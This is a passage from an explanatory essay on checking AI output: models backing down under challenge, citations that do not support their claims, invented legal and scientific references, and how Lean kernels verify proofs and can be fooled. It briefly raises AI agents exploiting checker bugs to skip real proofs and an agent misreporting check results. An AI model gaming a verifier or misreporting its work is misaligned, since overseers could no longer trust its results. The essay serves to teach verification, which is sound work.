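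Whether a model keeps or drops its claim is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The same kind of challenge can also have opposite effects on different models. When a challenge disputed the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than usual, while the small DeepSeek model kept its claim 25 points less often.

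The question works as a test only if a model drops wrong answers more readily than right ones. The study can't show whether models do this, because about 96% of their first answers to factual questions were correct. Even a model that does can mislead its user. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. When challenged, it keeps 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

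| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Share right at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps its answer | 630 | 50 | 93% |
| Model drops its answer | 270 | 50 | 84% |

If the model keeps its answer, the user's confidence should rise only from 90% to 93%. If it backs down, the original answer is still right 84% of the time, so a user who rejected the original answer whenever the model backed down would discard 270 right answers along with 50 wrong ones. If the model kept right and wrong answers equally often, the user would learn nothing by asking. Karnatak and colleagues want systems to keep signaling their limits appropriately when users ask for confirmation or object, which would make the replies easier to interpret.

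The baker would do better to ask for something he can check, such as the source of the 4% rent increase or which assumption, if wrong, would make the purchase a mistake. He would still have to check it himself or with help from a source whose errors are independent of the AI's. Models don't always provide such material unprompted. In Alnasser and colleagues' experiment, where the models had no search tools, only 12% of the replies named a source. When people challenged advice about their health, 57% of replies referred them to a doctor or another outside authority. Such a referral is probably more useful than an apology, because a doctor can examine the patient.

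## Why can a cited answer still be unchecked?

Suppose the baker does ask where the 4% rent increase came from. The chatbot cites and links to a 2025 report on shop rents by a firm of estate agents. He can now check the figure without relying on the chatbot, but he hasn't done so yet. However many citations an answer has, it remains unchecked until someone follows them up.

### One footnote, followed to the end

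He clicks the link and confirms within a minute that it opens a real report. The cover names the right firm but is dated 2021, so this isn't the edition cited in the footnote. He finds the 2025 edition on the firm's website ten minutes later.

The chatbot wrote that rents on his street would rise by 4% a year, and its footnote cites an 80-page report without a page number. After an hour and a half he finds the 4% in a table, but it is the average yearly rise in asking rents for shops across the whole region, so the report doesn't support the claim about his street.

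Even if it did, the figure might be unreliable. The firm earns commission when people buy shops, and the report doesn't explain how the firm collected the rent data. Finding out would take him an afternoon of phone calls. The chatbot may also have left out contrary evidence, such as a council survey showing rents falling on side streets like his. He couldn't discover that from the footnote. He would have to search as if the chatbot had cited nothing, and he could never be certain that he had found all the relevant evidence.

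| What the baker must establish | His time | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: there is such a source | 1 minute | Nearly all of it, by searching a database |
| Identity: it is the source in the footnote | 10 minutes | Most of it, by comparing titles, authors and dates |
| Support: it backs the sentence that cites it | 90 minutes, or 5 with a page number | Part of it, by comparing the passage with the sentence |
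| Reliability: it is likely to be right | An afternoon | Little, except where someone keeps a record of discredited sources |
| Omission: no important source disagrees | Open-ended | It can find more sources, but can't show that none are missing |

At these rates, he would need an hour to confirm that all sixty sources exist and 90 hours to confirm that they support what the chatbot wrote. Software performs best on the checks that were already quick.

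A claim can be true even if its citation is bad. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks court cases involving AI-invented material, says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they are right on the merits. Likewise, rents on the baker's street might rise by 4%, but the report gives him no good reason to expect it.

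### Sources the system never used

A source can support a claim without having been used to produce it. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering website that added citations after ChatGPT had written each answer. They entered the answer into a Google search and used the top results as its citations. Many of those pages may have supported the answer, but ChatGPT had not used any of them to write it.

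A reader who opens such a page and finds good evidence can rely on that evidence however the system found the page, just as she can check that 391 is 17 × 23 without knowing how a model found the factors. But she can be misled if she treats the existence of a supporting page as evidence in itself. Suppose 80% of a system's claims are true, and the system writes each claim before searching for a page that agrees with it. If it finds one for 95% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones, a claim with a citation is true about 86% of the time, only six points more than the system's claims overall. If it could find support for just 10% of its false claims, the figure would be 97%. Because almost every claim has been made somewhere on the web, 86% seems more realistic for systems that look only for agreement.

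Whether the chatbot took a figure from the source it cites also matters when that source turns out to be wrong. If the chatbot took the 4% from the agents' report and the firm withdraws the report, the baker knows he needs to redo his cash-flow projections. But if the chatbot got the figure from its training data and found the report afterwards, he still doesn't know what the figure is based on.

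Researchers can test whether a model used a source by removing it, asking again and seeing whether the answer changes, much as they test chains of thought with planted hints. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive, because the model may have got the same fact elsewhere, and a reader with only the finished text can't run the test. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten commercial models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses when nobody had asked for them, which suggests that some reference lists may exist mainly because the user wanted one.

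### What audits have found

The most recent audits concern Perplexity, an AI search engine that attaches sources to its answers. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), a post on a blog about AI's failings, summarises both. Haus Research checked 1,826 citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies and found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the cited figures. On questions about who runs a company, only 44.3% of citations passed.

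The 34.7% figure includes different kinds of failure. A page that won't open today may have been available when Perplexity fetched it. The test was also lenient, because a page could pass if it contained the right number, as the agents' report does, even if it didn't support the claim.

Trellner Research examined the sources behind Perplexity's product recommendations. Three linked websites had become the third-largest source by generating 215,128 "best software" pages aimed at AI search engines. A reader who opened one of these pages might well find exactly the claim that Perplexity attributed to it. She would notice that the page was unreliable only if she asked who made it and why.

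The broadest study of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions), and 20% had major accuracy problems. So at least 11% of answers had a serious sourcing problem but no major inaccuracy, and a reader who only wanted the facts might never have noticed the sourcing problem. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

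The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study also lists errors in identifying the source, such as crediting the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. Developers have since replaced the models, and the study's results were already somewhat better than those of a BBC study from earlier in 2025. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's assistants, but the list of ways a citation can fail is still useful.

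### How often people look

Readers could catch many of these failures, but few try. Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real ones with random ones from other people's questions.

The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so the baker's sixty footnotes may reassure him little more than one would. People checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Even this overstates how much they checked, because hovering over a citation to see its web address counted, whether or not they read the page. The participants had nothing at stake, so people buying a building might check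 more often.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. Citations added 0.39 points to trust, and random ones took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 that could easily be chance. When people uncovered a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, which was not significantly different from the rating for answers with no citations.

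People who checked citations also trusted the answers less. They may have lost trust because of what they saw, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Doubt probably came first in many cases, since people who uncovered a random, irrelevant citation did not rate later answers measurably lower. It is discouraging that seeing such a source had so little effect.

### Mata v. Avianca

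Lawyers have much stronger reasons to check their sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its own citations were real, the lawyers were opposing an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, reports that they turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. They then filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations.

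When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers who had filed them stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those as well, and they cited further cases that did not exist. Because the copies came from the same source as the citations, they were no evidence that the cases were real. A search of court records would have provided independent evidence of whether they were.

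In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and penalised them for standing by the invented decisions as well as for failing to check them. Charlotin also records seven misrepresentations of case law in the case, which became famous for the invented decisions.

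Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by late November 2026. Most of the people involved were representing themselves, but more than 800 cases involved licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider the total very large.

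In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still did (*The shelf life of LLM findings*, 2026).

However, Charlotin's database covers only errors that a court has found or discussed, and citations to nonexistent cases are the easiest errors to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The falling count is good evidence that fewer people are citing imaginary cases, but much weaker evidence about whether the real cases support what lawyers cite them for.

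### Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers have made the same mistake. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 computing-education papers from 2025 and 2026. Most were in the proceedings of one 2026 conference, where 2.3% of papers had at least one. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) screened 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 conferences in computational linguistics, a field where many people study language models, and then searched for each suspicious reference by hand. About 300 papers, or 1.7%, contained references that this search did not find.

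Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, studied a far larger set of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Nobody can look up every suspicious reference in a set that large, and some genuine references match no database entry because they contain a typo or cite an obscure source. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before people used language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in peer-reviewed papers on PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (where scientists post papers before peer review) and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for social science and law. Assuming that the trend up to August continued, they estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

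The excess could in principle have other causes, but it was larger in fields and individual papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use. An affected paper typically has one or two invented references among dozens of real ones, and careless authors who invented whole bibliographies don't account for most of the excess. If two of a paper's fifty references are invented, a referee who looks up five will miss both about four times in five.

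Recognizing an author's name doesn't protect readers from invented references either. Real scientists credited in invented references had on average 69% more publications than those credited in comparable real references.

### Why the duty to check wasn't enough

Lawyers are responsible for what they file, and scientists for their reference lists. Other people are then supposed to look at the work. Yet Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references passed arXiv's moderators. Auditing references isn't the moderators' job, though they did reject a disproportionate share of the affected papers. In a set of biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained after editors and referees had handled the papers.

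Part of the reason is probably that a reference used to be decent evidence that its author had seen the source. Inventing a convincing one took some effort and was plainly fraud, so referees and opposing lawyers could spend their time on the argument. A language model can invent one by accident in a second, but referees and lawyers are still in the habit of trusting references. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the opposing lawyers learned of the invented citations only after the court had demanded an explanation. In another case, a judge asked all parties to help flag such errors because they might otherwise go undetected and affect the outcome.

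The people who most need to check are often the least able to notice a problem. Senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers than those on comparable papers, and 32% had published nothing before. A newcomer doesn't know the literature well enough to find a title odd. Invented references were rarer in papers by larger teams, perhaps because a co-author was more likely to spot them.

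Training and exposure help less than one might hope. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. After he learned that some quotations in one of his filings were invented, he filed a correction that only deleted the quotation marks. This fixed the error that a search could detect, but he had avoided the slower work of reading the decisions, and his description of the cases was still wrong. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

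The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* gives a similar example. A lawyer in a foreclosure appeal cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side noticed, the lawyer acknowledged "a serious error" in a reply that cited more invented cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

Skipping the check may even seem worthwhile to a busy lawyer, since most citations are real and the fines are modest. But when a citation is fake, the client, the other side and the court bear much of the loss.

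### Repairs, and what gets past them

Most attempts to fix citations start with invented sources, because a computer can find them. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers developers a tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Someone still has to deal with the false alarms. Suppose 4 references in 1,000 are invented and the database lacks 11 of the genuine ones. Then 11 of the 15 flags are mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* likewise found that most suspicious-looking references were ordinary errors or valid variants.

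Comparing several models is another way to filter out invented citations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, keeping only citations that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. But models probably agree most readily on famous works, so the filter may remove the obscure study that contradicts them. Zhao and colleagues found a hint of this bias in papers with invented references, where even the real references leaned towards more productive and more cited authors.

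None of these filters tests whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will also pass a search in KeyCite, a commercial tool for checking cases, and perhaps a quick skim. Systems that use retrieval, fetching documents before writing an answer, should do better because the model can draw on the text. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may have improved.

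Quoting the exact passage would cut the baker's search of the report from 90 minutes to about five. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that they support the answer. The chatbot could quote "4.0%" accurately from the agents' table but leave out the heading, which shows that the figure covers asking rents across the region. The baker should therefore read the whole table and the notes under it.

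A second model can do some of that reading. Suppose 12 of the baker's 60 citations don't support their sentences. An automatic checker flags 10 of them, along with 3 of the 48 good ones. The baker reads the 13 flagged sources in about 20 hours, instead of reading all 60 in 90 hours, and misses 2 bad citations among the 47 he doesn't open. The time saved is well worth those 2 misses if the checker's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's. But if both models overlook table headings, the agents' report will pass the check, and the baker will have more confidence in it.

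Checking whether a source is reliable is harder to automate. Law is unusual in having citators, services that track whether a later court has overturned or weakened a decision. The established ones require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is building a free one. Nobody keeps such a record for estate agents' reports or for the software rankings that Trellner Research found.

Hicks advises that the safeguard against weak arguments in legal briefs is a lawyer who knows the client and the case. The same advice applies to omissions, including those outside law. The baker could ask another model to look for evidence against the 4%, and it might well find the council survey if the survey is online. If the only copy is on file at the planning office, he will have to ask the council.

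## How does a computer check a proof that nobody has read, and can it be fooled?

A council survey that the chatbot never mentioned could invalidate the baker's 4% figure. A proof written in Lean can't leave anything out in this way, because Lean rejects any proof that doesn't supply every step and declare every assumption. A computer can therefore check a proof that no person has read.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part ½, apart from a well-understood series at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions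 ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take seven years to read at a hundred pages a day. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day.

### Statement, proof and kernel

A formal proof traces every step back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People used to write these proofs by hand. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

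A very small one looks like this, in an example from Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that both sides turn out to be the same thing once you work them out. Lean builds the whole numbers by counting up from 0. If S means "the number after", then 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: n + 0 is n, and n + S(m) is S(n + m). Applying them gives

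$$2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4$$

The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, can apply these rules until both sides read S(S(S(S(0)))). If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the right-hand side would have one S too many and the kernel would reject the proof. (For speed, the kernel hands sums like this to an arithmetic library, so that library has to be correct too.)

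Longer proofs combine shorter ones. Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that kind. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof uses this function, the kernel only has to confirm that the function's input is a proof of A, a step programmers call type checking.

The Riemann proof contains an enormous number of steps, but they come in only a few kinds. Someone who trusts the kernel to handle those kinds correctly doesn't have to trust the author or follow the argument. A longer proof takes more computing time but uses the same rules. The rest of Lean, which fills in routine steps for authors, is large and complicated, but a mistake in that part normally does no harm because the kernel checks whatever that part produces.

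Besides the rules built into the kernel, Lean proofs normally start from three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and another lets a mathematician pick a member from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes objects equal when a mathematician has chosen to treat them as the same, as with 1:00 and 13:00 on a 12-hour clock. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, even if the dependence runs through thousands of files. It also reveals gaps, because an author who skips a step has to write the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean records as an axiom.

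A Lean file can compile without errors and still be misleading. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious one can interfere with the check. Sonny built seven tiny files that all compile, six of them misleading. An axiom audit exposes two of the six. A third skips the kernel, so only replaying the finished proof through the kernel exposes it. The other three use misleading definitions and pass every automatic check, so a person has to read them.

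A cautious user therefore exports the proof before checking it, as a plain data file that contains the raw proof and no programs to run. Anyone can give this file to whichever checker they like.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, short enough to fit in a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the false proof works.

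A false proof in Lean exploited a function that extracts part of a text. When the function was asked for one character at a position astronomically far past the end of a short text, its logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the entire original text. The proof used ordinary evaluation to show that the result was empty, and Lean's `native_decide` tactic, which runs compiled code and accepts the answer, to show that the same result contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Together these make an empty text equal to a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. For example, if 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number shows that it equals 0, so all numbers are equal.

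The kernel had not made a mistake. It can't confirm what compiled code computes, so Lean records each result from `native_decide` as an extra axiom. The audit of the false proof lists the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Anyone who knows the standard three can see that the proof also relies on the compiler working correctly.

Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

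### The Collatz "disproof"

An axiom audit does not protect against an error in the kernel itself, as a more serious case had shown that July. The Collatz conjecture is that every whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance and without any `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another language, Rust. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces this to two unrelated bugs.

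The first bug was in the official kernel. Lean lets users define new types, including types that contain themselves inside some other container, as a folder can hold a list of folders. To handle these nested types, the kernel builds an auxiliary copy of the definition. Some containers also take a phantom parameter, an input that their contents never use. The copy left out this input, so the kernel never type-checked it. Someone could put a nonsensical expression there and derive `False`, the statement that should have no proof.

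Lean's front end would have caught the bad expression, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could be exploited even through comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

The second bug was in nanoda, which did check the input that the official kernel missed. But an older version of nanoda did not verify the name of a type when a proof extracted one part of a compound object, and the false proof put such an expression in the input that the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but the disproof had passed the outdated version.

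On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs surfaced so close together, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that AI models had recently become strong enough to find the Lean bug. That seems plausible because, according to Lean's release notes, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug that month with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though that one couldn't get past comparator.

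Kernel bugs of this kind matter mainly when someone, or some system, searches for whatever the checker will accept. A careless mathematician might get an inequality backwards, but is very unlikely to write a nested type with a nonsensical phantom parameter by accident. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people worried AI agents might exploit a bug to avoid the effort of a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to.

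### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the Collatz episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he says he doesn't know of any case where one caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing whole proofs so that others can recheck them to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the towing has broken your car and the spare doesn't work either.

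Paulson complains partly that storing proofs uses memory unnecessarily. Since the 1970s, some proof assistants have worked without storing them. They make "theorem" a protected data type, and the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules of inference can create anything of that type, so every theorem must have a proof. He also complains that systems that do store proofs tend to put too much in the kernel. Lean's kernel handles nested types directly, and the bug was in that code. Isabelle's developers derived such types from more basic principles, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. Paulson admits that this is tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to anyone who cares most about soundness.

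De Moura reached the opposite conclusion two days later. He thinks independent checking still works as long as people keep both programs up to date, because fooling both checkers took a different bug in each. He also reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them.

That is good evidence against Paulson's suggestion that a second checker serves no purpose, but it isn't quite the case he asked for. People were looking for these bugs, so nanoda didn't save anyone from a false theorem they had believed. Lean's release notes also describe a later bug, in which the kernel failed to reject a badly formed term, and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.

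A second checker helps less the more often it shares bugs with the first. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a usable bug in each. If the bugs are unrelated, the chance of finding one in both is 1 in 10,000. If one bug in ten affects both programs, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. The second checker is still well worth running, but it gives about a tenth of the protection it would if the bugs were unrelated. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug too because its code for new types was ported from the official kernel.

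Paulson's advice about small kernels still looks sound. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic, and in August Breitner released a tool that builds Lean's complicated types from five basic ones, with proofs that the constructions behave properly. Paulson had wondered why systems like Lean couldn't do something like this.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Running more checkers makes a shared mistake less likely but can't rule it out. Breitner wanted a checker that was mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. On 30 July he asked Claude to build something slightly different, a checker that would justify every step in set theory as it ran. It eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

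The later program, con-leche, has a proof about the checker itself, so it doesn't need to justify each step separately. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof "under heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which interprets each statement as a set and each proof of it as a member of that set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`.

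This proof assumes that set theory is itself free of contradictions. Some assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro established that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard set theory, stays consistent after one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinities so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) sharpens this result by proving that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that enlarged set theory. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in this form, so anyone who accepts the larger infinities has no logical reason to distrust a valid Lean proof of it.

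Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, executing roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof covers con-leche's code as written, but a computer runs the compiled version, and the compiler could have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler might corrupt con-leche, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug.

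Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all alongside the official kernel.

### Certifying 17 million lines

A week before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a list on Xena of four questions to ask about any Lean proof. As Torres summarises them, they are whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a kernel bug. The certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), answers them in that order.

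The first was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The code was a bigger job. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Pengowray counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files (called modules), an average of 99 lines each. Two of the files contain the whole claim, and the rest supply what those two cite. Some files import others in chains up to 203 long, so even with unlimited computers, compiling them would take 203 successive rounds. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file.

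Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted the most detailed early results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which rules out the possibility that anyone had quietly changed a definition.

The axiom audit covered the Riemann hypothesis and four other theorems, including the hypothesis's extension to a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. All five depend only on the three standard axioms. This matters because Alpöge's proof uses Lean 4.33.1, which still had the mismatch that Trail of Bits exploited. If the proof had relied on that mismatch, the audit would have listed a fourth axiom.

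Members of the Lean community wrote a separate "challenge" file to check whether the code proves the right theorem. The file states the results using only Mathlib and leaves the proofs blank. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly those statements.

The kernel checks went less smoothly, though none of them rejected the proof. The official kernel accepted every module in a replay, and nanoda accepted the full export. Lean4lean ran out of its allotted steps on five modules and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict because they didn't support one kind of type that the proof uses. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. When Sutherland last updated these results, on the evening of 20 November, the official kernel was still checking the export. By the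 following afternoon, the communities reported that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the export.

#### Who could repeat it?

Anyone who wants to check the proof can download the export instead of compiling 17 million lines. The export is 7.7 gigabytes compressed and about 62 gigabytes unpacked. They don't need to trust Sutherland's copy, because a checker would reject a corrupted proof, and they can make the much smaller challenge file themselves from Mathlib.

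Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads. Con-leche took less than four minutes on 64 threads and needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes for the full set of checks. Most laptops have less than that, but a university department has suitable machines, and anyone can rent one for a few dollars an hour. The user needs to be comfortable typing commands but doesn't need to know any number theory.

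On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The shorter length made checking easier still and left much less room to hide an exploit. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already checked the original on the university's servers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two versions of the official kernel and all four of the other checkers accepted the short version in a five-hour run.

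Future proofs may be harder to recheck. De Moura says some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and that the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far. If a billion-line library produced as much data per line as the Riemann proof, its export would be about 3.5 terabytes.

#### How independent are the checks?

Claude found the proof with Alpöge and wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The verification may seem less independent because Claude was involved in both the proof and the checks.

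The use of Claude Code is the least worrying part. An agent could misreport a result, but anyone who ran the same program on the same file would find out, and many people ran it. Con-leche needs more thought because it protects against different things than the other checkers do.

| Checker | What its agreement adds | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Each step follows Lean's rules | Its own code and Lean's rules |
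| Nanoda | Protection against slips in the official kernel's code | Its own code and the same rules |
| Lean4lean | Some further protection, though part of it is a port of the official kernel | Its own code and the same rules |
| Con-leche | A proof that it can't accept a false theorem | The official kernel, set theory, and Lean's compiler |
| Con-ron | Protection against bugs in Lean's compiler | Con-leche's proof, Aeneas, and Rust's compiler |

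The first three all apply Lean's rules, so they could agree and all be wrong if those rules allowed a contradiction. Con-leche's soundness proof addresses this worry, but the official kernel checked that proof using Lean's rules, so a contradiction in them could in principle also produce a worthless proof that con-leche is sound. People can avoid this circularity because con-leche's proof follows a model of Lean's logic that Carneiro had already worked out, and they can examine that argument without running Lean.

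Claude also wrote con-leche, but Breitner and others don't have to take Claude's word that the program is sound, because they can check its proof, as they can check the Riemann proof. Even if Claude had slipped a flaw into con-leche, an invalid Riemann proof would have had to exploit that flaw and also get past the official kernel and nanoda, which Claude didn't write. Someone who ignored con-leche and con-ron to avoid relying on Claude's work would still have two separately written checkers that accepted the proof. Those two have shared a bug before, so con-leche adds protection, but the certificate doesn't depend on it.

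An AI could also have found a bug that all of these programs share. Nobody can rule that out completely, but the same proof would have to exploit the bug in every checker, including those that outsiders contributed in several programming languages. A mistake in the theorem's statement would be a far simpler explanation, since every kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

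## Does the checked statement say what people think it says?

Kernels cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If she types a 3 where she meant a 2, every kernel will check the proof against the statement with the 3. To find the mistake, someone has to compare what the statement means in Lean with what the theorem is supposed to mean.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

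Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In his post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be nonzero fixes it.

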